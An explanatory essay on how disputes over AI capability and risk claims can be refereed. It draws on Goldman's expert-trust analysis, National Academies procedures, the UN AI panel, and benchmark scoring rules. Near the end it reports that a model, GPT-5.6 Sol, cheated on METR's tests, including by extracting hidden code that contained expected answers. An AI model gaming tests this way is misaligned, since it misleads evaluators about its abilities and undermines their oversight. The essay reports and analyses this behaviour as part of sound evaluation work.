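# Resolving disputes over AI risk and capability claims when one side rejects the referee

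## What is disputed, and who usually referees it

Developers, governments, academics and campaigners disagree about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and how much harm they could cause. Most of their claims are technical enough that outsiders look to experts to act as a referee, meaning a person, panel or institution that people ask to decide a disputed claim. Scientists settle many disagreements this way. In AI it often fails because one side believes the referee is ignorant of the field, in somebody's pay or already committed to the other side, so the verdict persuades only the people who already agreed with it.

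### Four kinds of claim

A good part of the confusion comes from packing different claims into one argument. Cybersecurity shows most of them at once.

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do under stated conditions. At a June hearing, for example, Representative Andy Ogles told his colleagues that frontier models (the most advanced of the day) can discover and exploit unknown software flaws on their own (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). A test can confirm or refute this claim once someone has specified the model, tools and software.

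A risk claim states how likely and how severe a harm from AI is. In 2026 experts writing for the US National Academies, a private body that advises the federal government on science, judged that AI will probably favour attackers over defenders in the near term because it reduces the time, skill and effort an attack takes. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* summarises their reasoning. Someone could accept everything Ogles said about capability and still reject this judgment because they think defenders will use the same models to patch faster. Testing the model alone can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how quickly thousands of organisations fix their software.

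Some statements that look like risk claims give no probability. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations (UN) panel on AI, warned in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million could agree with him, and so could someone who puts it at one in three.

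Other disputes are about definitions. Two people can agree about everything today's best models can do and still disagree about whether those models are "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). One may mean a system that handles most office work about as well as a typical employee, and the other a system that beats nearly every professional in every field. The same model can meet the first definition and fail the second, so more testing won't settle their dispute.

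A policy choice is a decision about what to do, such as the executive order President Trump signed two days before the hearing. It told officials to develop a classified process for measuring AI cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the order because they weigh secrecy, cost and state power differently. In a few sentences, Ogles combined a claim about what the models can do, a claim that the threat is already changing, and the policy judgment that "the president is right to act".

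Separating the claims matters because each needs a different kind of referee. A testing laboratory can report whether a model found a flaw, but it has no special standing on whether the government should get early access to models. And when everyone expects a capability finding to decide the policy, the side that stands to lose the policy dispute has a motive to attack the finding and the people who made it.

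### The usual referees

Six kinds of institution do most of the refereeing.

- National academies appoint committees of volunteer experts to write reports on questions that a sponsor, often a government agency, pays them to study.
- International scientific panels bring together experts from many countries to assess the evidence for governments. The UN's panel has 40 members and published its preliminary report in July 2026.
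- Government testing institutes run their own tests on models. The US one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is to examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Until 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* places within a wider shift of approach under Trump.
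- Non-profit evaluators, such as METR in California, test models with whatever access the developer grants and publish what they find.
- Journals send a manuscript to a few specialists, and an editor decides on the strength of their comments.
- Courts let each side call experts, and a judge decides which of them a jury may hear (a science court, where scientists argue before other scientists, is a different proposal).

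### Why outsiders cannot simply check the experts

All six rely on the public taking somebody's word. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked when a layperson can rationally do that if the experts contradict one another. His novice has no opinions in the field that she is willing to rely on. Two people who claim expertise tell her incompatible things, and she has to decide whom to believe without time to retrain. Scientists judging their colleagues are better off, because they can compare a colleague's answers with their own.

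*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, describes two options for the novice. She can try to assess the issue herself, or she can assess the reliability of the experts. Goldman chooses the second because training gives the experts too large an advantage on the issue itself. He lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

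Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because much of what an expert asserts is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. She can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never rebuts any, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that quickness and polish mislead, and that coached witnesses have plenty of both. There are many public debates about AI, but companies hold much of the evidence privately. An expert who fails to answer may have no argument or may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the audience cannot tell which.

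Counting heads runs into a problem of independence, which Goldman proves with a little probability. Let H be the disputed claim. When expert X endorses H, the novice should multiply her odds on H by this ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

When expert Y then endorses H as well, she multiplies again by:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

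Suppose each expert would endorse H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. If the novice starts at even odds, X's endorsement raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If Y reached the same view independently, Y's endorsement raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y would agree with X whether or not H were true, so the novice should stay at 80%. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow when H is true than when it is false. So a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group of dependent ones. An open letter on AI with hundreds of signatures may therefore carry the weight of only a handful of opinions if the signatories share teachers and employers and have all read the same few test results. Outsiders seldom know how much the signatories share in these ways.

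Credentials have the same weakness. Goldman points out that candidates earn a degree or an accreditation by satisfying established experts with their methods and beliefs, which makes it another form of agreement among experts. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can build and train models, but no comparable qualification exists for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A sceptic can therefore accept the doctorate while denying that it bears on the risk claim at all.

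Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Many of the people who know most about frontier models are paid by the developers, so a novice has good reason to ask about their interests. But Goldman's rule is easy to apply only when one expert has a distorting interest and the rival has none. A developer's employee has reason to exaggerate what the product can do and downplay the harm it might cause, while a researcher whose grants depend on AI being dangerous has reason to exaggerate the danger. Goldman also worries about whole research communities that overstate the strength of their evidence to keep their funding, and nearly everyone in this field could be accused of that.

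Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, and he argues that novices can judge them because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be open to anyone at another. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right, especially when there were more than two possible answers, has shown her expertise to people who don't share it.

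Some AI forecasts can be checked, such as a forecast that a model will solve a named problem by a named date. But the track records are short, because the current generation of systems is only a few years old, and they are uneven. Capability forecasts can be checked every few months, while a forecast of catastrophe is confirmed only once, when it is too late to reward the forecaster. Until then, each year without a catastrophe is roughly what both the worried and the unworried expected. Success at predicting test scores also doesn't establish that someone is good at predicting harm.

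### The regress of judges

Someone who doubts the experts can also doubt a judge appointed to assess them, and then whoever vouches for that judge, and the doubter never logically has to stop. Courts have faced this problem for a century. According to Goldman, the governing American test for scientific testimony from 1923 to 1993 was whether its method had won general acceptance in its field, which amounts to asking more experts. Since 1993 judges have weighed four criteria, including general acceptance and peer review. American judges can also consult a reference manual on scientific evidence that the National Academies help produce. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) reports that one contested chapter is now under review.

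Goldman's answer is for the chain to end in something the novice can see for herself. If she has watched a few experts be right repeatedly, she can extend some trust to the people they trained or vouch for, and then even the number of experts on each side begins to count as evidence. He calls the result "decidedly mixed", and points out that a juror has no chance to look up a witness's record. In AI, the chain can end in something observable for a fair number of capability claims. For most claims about severe risk it cannot, or not yet, so the parties need some other reason to accept a referee.

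### How a National Academies study is made

Institutions have long dealt with the regress through procedure, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are the standard American case. Congress chartered the original academy in 1863 as a non-governmental adviser. Federal agencies are the National Academies' main sponsors, and FABBS's *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) describes the organization as independent but heavily dependent on federal money, a point its critics cite against it.

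Staff and board members negotiate with the sponsor over a study's budget, its duration and the "statement of task" that defines its question. A governing committee then approves the statement, changes it or turns the study down. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, sponsors have no control over how the study is conducted once the task and budget are final. A sponsor who wants a particular answer therefore has to influence the wording of the question before then.

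Staff then collect nominations, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional committee of unpaid members. For committees covered by the federal law on advisory bodies, the public has 20 days to object, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. The Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. A conflict is an interest, usually financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. A person with a conflict cannot serve unless the Academies can find nobody else who is qualified, available and unconflicted, in which case they must disclose the conflict. The Academies expect members to have points of view and try to balance them across the committee.

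The committee gathers evidence mostly in public and deliberates in private. Any member may publish a dissent. The draft then goes to outside reviewers, whose comments reach the committee without names attached. The National Academies ask these reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. One or two further experts decide whether the committee has answered the comments adequately. The sponsor sees the report only after this and cannot ask for changes. The Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report but never their comments, so a distrustful reader cannot check how thorough the review was.

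Under their *Principles and practices that guide our work*, the National Academies also decline work for which the evidence is insufficient and commit to avoiding projects that require value judgments. That excludes many policy choices, and probably some risk claims about systems that nobody has built yet.

Kearney's overview from late September 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, lists 2025 consensus reports on the future of work and on biotechnology, and a 2026 publication on cybersecurity. The biotechnology report comes closest to settling capability claims. Its committee found in March 2025 that AI-enabled biological tools could design toxins, could do only limited work towards making existing pathogens more virulent, and could not design a new virus (Homeland Security Newswire, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). These findings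 apply to the tools of early 2025 and need rechecking as the tools change. The cybersecurity publication is a "rapid expert consultation", a quicker and lighter format that the National Academies say carries no consensus findings, conclusions or recommendations. Its judgment that attackers will benefit first is therefore expert opinion and lacks the standing of a committee verdict.

The National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence* is a consensus study in progress, with funding from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development. The National Academies' *Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts*, which is to follow the technology and its long-term risks, is listed as "in formation" on the Academies' website. Neither Kearney's overview nor the list in the National Academies'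 *Artificial Intelligence*, which runs to April 2026, includes a consensus report on whether general-purpose models could escape human control. The UN panel did address that question, and warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

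## Finding out why a party rejects the referee

People who reject a referee usually give a reason, and the reason determines what would help. Appointing better-qualified members may satisfy someone who thinks a panel doesn't understand the subject, but not someone who objects to its funding. So before anyone proposes a new panel or test, it is worth asking the objector what is wrong with the existing one and what would fix it.

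### Seven objections and what would answer them

The UN's scientific panel on AI drew most of the usual objections soon after its preliminary report came out. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) set out these objections and proposed ways to address them. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

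Money is the easiest objection to state. The panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues want full disclosure and a common pool of money, so that nobody can link one government's contribution to a particular output. That would answer critics who suspect a donor of buying a conclusion, but not those who distrust rich donors as a class. Tucker and colleagues also find it awkward that three wealthy governments and a fund with roots in the technology industry pay for a panel that warns about concentrated power.

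A party may object to the members because of a conflict of interest or what the National Academies call a point of view. A researcher who owns shares in a developer can declare them, sell them or sit out the relevant discussion. These steps don't remove a conviction, so the only remedy for a point of view is to appoint someone who disagrees. The European Medicines Agency publishes its members' declarations of financial interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing the declarations and having a committee that can apply rules on who must step aside.

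Sometimes a party accepts the members but objects to who chose them. UN member states appointed the AI panel from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and its secretariat sits inside a UN office with its own policy mandate. Disclosures by individual members would not satisfy a party that objects to that arrangement. Such a party needs a different appointing body or a share in the appointments. Tucker and colleagues ask for a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

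When a party objects to secrecy, the obvious remedy is to publish. According to the panel's report, no member endorses every point, but readers can't tell which points the members disputed or why. Publishing meeting summaries, the evidence submitted and the minority views would fix that. Some evidence has to stay private, such as the working details of a cyberattack. The nearest substitute for publishing it is to let someone the objector trusts examine it.

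A doubt about competence calls for better methods or extra expertise. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Anyone who objects to that test wants the testers to read the full record of what the agent did. Bringing in more independent testers who use the same method would not fix the problem.

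Even an independent, competent referee can depend on one side's evidence. The UN panel warned that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But according to Tucker and colleagues, the panel's own capability claims rely heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them. The panel could address this by stating where each number came from and how much it discounted each one. It would be better still to have someone without a stake repeat the measurements.

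The remaining objection is that the party expects to lose. People seldom admit this, so they usually raise one of the other six objections instead, and when that is fixed they raise another. No change to the referee will help, because the party has no reason to want a good one. Lowering the stakes of the verdict might help. A developer who expects an adverse finding to end a product will fight any evaluator, but might tolerate one whose finding leads to a delay and a second test.

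### Telling a principled objection from a tactical one

Nobody can observe an objector's motives directly, but three questions give some evidence about them.

One test is whether the objector complained before knowing the result. Someone who protested on the day a committee was formed can't have been reacting to its verdict. But if everyone can guess what the committee will conclude, an early complaint may be an attempt to discredit the conclusion in advance. It is also fair to complain late when the facts behind the complaint were hidden until then.

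One test is whether the objector will name a referee or procedure they would accept. Willingness to do so is strong evidence of good faith, because they might then lose under the arrangement they chose. A few people can honestly answer that nobody is fit to judge, for example because they think the evidence on long-run catastrophe is too thin for any verdict, but they should then be equally reluctant to announce a verdict themselves.

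Would the same rule disqualify the objector's own experts? A campaigner who rejects every scientist with industry funding should also be uneasy about scientists funded by organisations that exist to warn about AI.

Tucker and colleagues do well on the second question, since they list five repairs and say who should carry out each. They are harder to assess on timing because they wrote after the panel had reported, and some of their complaints concern what it said. They think it gave too much room to catastrophic risk and too little to existing regulation. But the procedures they ask for would constrain a panel with the opposite emphasis just as much. On consistency, they name the sources of their laboratory's grants (the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation) but not the amounts or conditions, the same omission they criticise in the panel. An opinion article has less influence than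 a UN report, so a lighter standard is defensible, though they don't argue for one.

A tactical objection can still be correct, because someone who attacks a referee only to avoid losing may find a real conflict of interest along the way. The three questions help predict whether a repair will satisfy the objector, but the referee may need the repair even if it won't.

### The National Academies and climate science

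The 2026 fight over the US National Academies shows how mixed the motives for rejecting a referee, and the merits of doing so, can be. One document in dispute is the climate science chapter of the reference manual for federal judges, which the Academies published at the end of 2025 with the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education arm. The other is a July 2026 committee report on attribution science, the field that estimates how much climate change influenced a particular flood or heatwave. Both are relevant to nearly two dozen lawsuits that could cost fossil fuel companies billions of dollars.

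Twenty-seven Republican attorneys general attacked the chapter in January, and the Judicial Center removed it from its online manual. Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, declined to take it off the Academies' own website. In May, 11 Republican lawmakers asked the White House to investigate whether to bar the Academies from federal funding. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that President Trump told officials to consider barring them on 19 July, three days after the attribution report came out. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Academies partly gave way on 7 August, taking the chapter down while an independent review examined how they had produced it. They stressed that the review was not about the validity of climate science, and did not say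 who would conduct it. They expected it to finish by the autumn, but it was still unpublished when the commentator Heins wrote *An Old Climate Lawyers' Legacy*, some time after 5 October.

The critics' best evidence came late, in emails that the House Judiciary Committee released in the autumn and that Pielke describes in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*. In December 2022 an adviser at the Academies invited Michael Burger to write the chapter and suggested that his 2020 law review article already contained much of the material. Burger runs a climate law centre at Columbia University and is affiliated with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing the oil companies. He disclosed this, and in March 2023 the Judicial Center told him that the manual's overseers thought he should not be an author. The next day he assured the two remaining authors, both colleagues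 of his, that he would keep contributing "behind the scenes", and an April draft contained his edits.

One of those authors, Jessica Wentz, had written in March 2026 that Burger wrote none of the text, and that the passages reused from the 2020 article came from sections she and her co-author had written. Pielke thinks the emails flatly contradict her. They show that Burger edited a draft after the Judicial Center had asked him to step aside, but whether he wrote any of the published text depends on how much of that editing survived. Pielke is also a party to the dispute, since he had alleged ghost authorship before the emails appeared. The manual's authors defended the chapter, calling its peer review "extensive and rigorous", and 16 Democratic lawmakers asked the Judicial Center to restore it.

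The complaint about Burger does well on the tests of good faith. Critics made it after publication, but outsiders hadn't seen the emails before then. The rule behind the complaint is also hard to dismiss as partisan, because the Judicial Center had applied it to Burger three years earlier.

The timing of the complaints about the attribution committee counts more in their favour, but the complaints are harder to judge overall. Zhang traces them to the committee's first meeting in November 2024, 20 months before the report. The critics objected to members' involvement in climate litigation and to private sponsors such as the Bezos Earth Fund. In January 2025 the Academies removed a member who led an advocacy group's work on climate litigation, the same day an oil industry blog criticised her. Another member resigned because she feared that conservative groups and the administration would target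 the panel. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said in July that opponents had spent weeks campaigning against the report because they feared its findings. She may be right about some of them, since the committee was updating a 2016 report in a field that had visibly advanced, and critics could have guessed the new report's general direction.

Some of the criticism was also careless. *Die Klima-Begutachtung der National Academies muss wirklich unabhängig sein* (2026), from the German climate-sceptic group EIKE, claims that the removed member helped to shape the report for years, but by Zhang's dates she left about two months after the first meeting. EIKE's stronger criticism is that the report thanks Burger, who spoke to the committee, without mentioning his law firm.

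The critics split on whether they would accept a different referee. The House Republicans' letter of May complained that the chapter had lacked independent review by scientists with differing views, which the Academies could supply. EIKE demanded a truly independent process review before anyone knew what it would find. Both are requests for a better referee. Cutting off all federal money, by contrast, would not improve the chapter and would stop studies that have no connection with climate.

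Both sides have been inconsistent in their objections. The Supreme Court scheduled a challenge to the climate lawsuits for October. According to Clark, conservative groups called for an investigation of Justice Elena Kagan because she wrote the manual's foreword, although she testified that she had not read the chapter. Others called on Justice Samuel Alito to withdraw from the case because he owns shares in oil companies, though not the ones named in the case. A rule that excluded one justice for such indirect ties would probably exclude the other, so anyone who makes only one of these complaints should explain the difference.

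The Academies' partial retreat addresses the right objection, since the complaint about Burger concerns process. But they acted less than three weeks after the president threatened their funding, so critics can read the retreat as an admission of fault and supporters can read it as giving in to pressure. An equally thorough review in January would have avoided both readings. The damage may also spread further than it should, to the Academies' committee studies, including those on AI. Heins notes that Neil Shubin, the new president of the National Academy of Sciences, said the chapter had followed a different process from the Academies' ordinary reports, so a flaw in that process is weak evidence about the committee studies.

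### Did the Academies repeat a developer's claims?

The Academies' 2026 publication on AI and cybersecurity drew a different objection, that it relied on one side's evidence. flyingpenguin's *The National Academies Launders Mythos*, a post on a personal blog, accuses the publication of passing off Anthropic's marketing as established fact. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations, on the ground that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

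The blog's most specific charge is that a chart credits Mythos's score of 83.1% on a test called CyberGym to the 2025 paper that introduced the test. If so, the credit is wrong, because the score is Anthropic's own. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave models the source code of real software and a description of a known flaw, and asked them to write something that would trigger the flaw. Across 1,507 such flaws, the best combination of model and software succeeded about 20% of the time. The Mythos score appears in a later summary, also titled *CyberGym*, as 0.83. A reader who saw only the academic citation would mistake a company's result for an independent one.

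The blog goes further and calls the score false, but its evidence for this is weaker. It cites the security company Aisle, which found that eight open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) could detect a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. Aspen Digital similarly reports that the engineer Niels Provos replicated some of the Mythos results using ordinary commercial models with a good harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). These findings are a reason to doubt that Mythos is unique, but they don't show that it scored anything other than 83%. The blog also emphasises how few of the flaws have been fixed. Aspen Digital confirms that maintainers had patched only 75 by 22 May, but attributes this to a shortage of people to write and check the fixes. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

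Organizations other than Anthropic can also check what Mythos does. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and CyberScoop reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No language model had solved any of them before April 2025.

Bliss, England and Vigna (2026) take personal responsibility for the content of *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, published by the National Academies. A family fund paid for it, and none of the three lists an AI developer as an affiliation. The reference list includes pages by Anthropic and OpenAI, but also the UK institute and a post in which Berkeley researchers explain how they broke leading AI benchmarks. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* also warns in its executive summary that there are no widely accepted frameworks for measuring how well AI performs cyber tasks. It is therefore much more cautious than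 it appears from the blog, though a general warning about measurement doesn't excuse crediting a particular number to the wrong source.

The National Academies list five outside reviewers, who did not see the final draft. The authors consulted experts including Dawn Song, a co-author of the CyberGym paper, which makes the alleged slip more surprising.

The main conclusion, that attackers will benefit first, rests on defensive work being harder to speed up than attacks, so it stands whether or not Mythos is special. If cheap open models can find the same flaws, as the blog insists, attackers have more tools and restricting access to Mythos achieves less. The authors themselves say such restrictions are unlikely to last.

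The blog's author had been attacking Anthropic's claims since April, two months before the Academies published, and he says he would be satisfied by a list of verified flaws with steps to reproduce them, followed by independent review. Both are good signs. But he rejects Anthropic's number because a vendor reported it, while relying on results that Aisle and Cisco reported about their own work. If he applied a consistent rule, he would treat all three as provisional until someone else had repeated them.

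### Who the American testing centre answers to

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit in the Commerce Department, recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Critics object to who controls it and what it keeps secret.

In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. On 8 November, AP said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP relied on two anonymous former officials, but the October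 story cited a White House official for much the same plan, so the basic fact is probably right. The centre also has no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, and his replacement lasted a few months.

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. In defence of the move, the White House official quoted in October said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. Some people also expect the move to bring more prominence and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. There are also sound reasons not to publish instructions for breaking into computers.

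Those reasons still allow the centre to publish its methods and overall ratings while withholding the dangerous details. A director with a fixed term would also be harder to pressure. These two steps would answer most of the critics' objections without moving anybody back to Commerce. The critics also raised their concern before the new arrangement had produced any verdict they could dislike.

OpenAI's lobbying to preserve the centre is weak evidence of whether the centre is independent. The company may value honest testing, but it may also prefer a civilian unit it knows to security officials who could delay its releases. Analysts said in June that developers were worried about such delays.

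### What a biased referee's verdict is worth

Suppose nobody repairs the referee. Its verdicts can still be informative, provided the audience knows which way it leans and roughly how far.

A referee that leans towards alarm might call 90% of dangerous systems "dangerous", but also 60% of safe ones. If it judged 50 dangerous systems and 50 safe ones, it would call 45 of the dangerous ones and 30 of the safe ones "dangerous", so 45 of its 75 "dangerous" verdicts (60%) would be right. It would call the other 25 systems "safe", and 5 of those (20%) would in fact be dangerous.

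Someone who starts at even odds should therefore move from 50% to 60% on hearing "dangerous", and to 20% on hearing "safe". Multiplying the odds, as Goldman does with experts, gives the same answer. Hearing "dangerous" multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and hearing "safe" multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or one quarter.

The unexpected verdict is more informative because the referee rarely gives it by mistake. An alarmist says "dangerous" even on thin evidence, so that verdict does little to separate dangerous systems from safe ones. The same person usually says "safe" only when the evidence is good enough to overcome their lean toward "dangerous". Other referees compare as follows, again from even odds.

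| Referee | Says "dangerous" if it is | Says "dangerous" if it is safe | Chance of danger after "dangerous" | Chance of danger after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards alarm | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Leans towards reassurance | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Ignores the evidence | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A "safe" verdict from the alarmist is exactly as strong evidence as one from the even-handed referee. Suppose an alarmist and a reassuring referee work independently. If the alarmist says "dangerous" and the reassuring referee says "safe", as everyone expected, the verdicts cancel out and the audience's estimate of the chance of danger returns to 50%. If both say "dangerous", it rises to about 86%.

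The two sides of a dispute often disagree about the referee's lean. A person who thinks the referee ignores the evidence will treat even its surprising verdicts as noise. People may also disagree about the direction of the lean. When Anthropic describes its own model as dangerous, some listeners give the claim extra weight because it could cost the company sales. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in R&D World, called the restricted release of Mythos "very much a PR play", and on his view the claim is what a company with something to sell would say. People disagree about CAISSI in the same way. Critics fear that White House control will make it too gentle with the industry, while developers fear that security officials will be too quick to call a model risky. Until outsiders know which fear is justified, they can't tell which of its verdicts would be surprising.

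Outside pressure can also make a surprising verdict less informative. A publisher withdrawing its own chapter is normally strong evidence of a fault, because publishers prefer to defend their work. But the Academies withdrew theirs under a threat to their funding, so the withdrawal is much weaker evidence. The 2023 emails are better evidence, because the people who wrote them were not defending themselves to anyone at the time.

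A referee may also withhold verdicts that somebody dislikes. If outsiders knew that CAISSI had tested a model and that it published only reassuring results, they could treat its silence as a warning. But it has stopped publishing altogether, so they can't infer anything from its silence about a particular model.

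## Turning the quarrel into a question that can be decided

People often ask referees questions that nobody could answer, such as whether a model is "dangerous" or "human-level", and each side then interprets the verdict in its own way. A decidable question has a resolution rule, which the parties agree on in advance and which specifies which observation counts as which answer. The choice of rule can change the answer. Twice in 2026, a leading model got two very different results on the same test, depending on a rule that reasonable people could have written either way.

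### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

The evaluator METR is best known for a measure called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Testers run a model six times on each of over a hundred software tasks, most of which paid professionals have also been timed on. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task took a person. The curve falls because longer tasks are usually harder, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model itself spends working.

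In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same harness.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

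An invented example shows how one rule can move the result so far. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, and day-long tasks lie beyond its horizon. The rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the testers discard the cheating attempts. Either rate puts day-long tasks within the horizon.

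Each rule has some merit. An employer who wants to hand over real work needs to know how often the model does what it was told, so cheating should count as failure. Someone worried about hacking may answer that finding hidden code also takes skill, although not the skill the tasks were meant to measure. Counting cheating as failure may also understate what the model could do without cheating, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly. Throwing out the attempts avoids that guess, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. So one person can quote 11 hours and another 270 without either lying. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

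The threshold matters as well. Suppose two people had asked whether Sol's horizon was longer than 24 hours. By the central estimates, the answer is no if cheating counts as failure and yes otherwise. That threshold is also too high for this test, because METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If they had asked about 8 hours, the answer would have been yes under all three rules. They would still have needed to agree to go by the central estimate, because the interval under the strictest rule starts at 5 hours.

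On risk, METR did conclude that Sol's software skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion will be less convincing to anyone who distrusts OpenAI.

### Did GPT-6 Astra score 62.7% or 99.9%?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, run by a non-profit called the ARC Prize Foundation. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, scores each level by comparing the number of actions the model took with the number taken by a middling performer among the people who finished that level:

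level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 earns 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the human figure, later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. Because the ratio of human to model actions is squared, a model that forgets what it has learned and has to explore again loses most of its marks.

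Under the original rules, ARC Prize allowed no special harness for official scores. It gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model and not the skill of whoever built software around it. It had good evidence that a harness could greatly change a score. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

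OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected in July to the official set-up, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Neither setting is specific to puzzle games, so ARC Prize's evidence against purpose-built harnesses doesn't count against them. A better argument for the official set-up is that models are easier to compare when they all take the test under the same conditions.

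When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with a Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. The Standard harness is used to compare models through one minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", so the choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

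OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test at 99.9%. A critic who replied that the real figure was 62.7% would also have been quoting ARC Prize correctly. The mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise.

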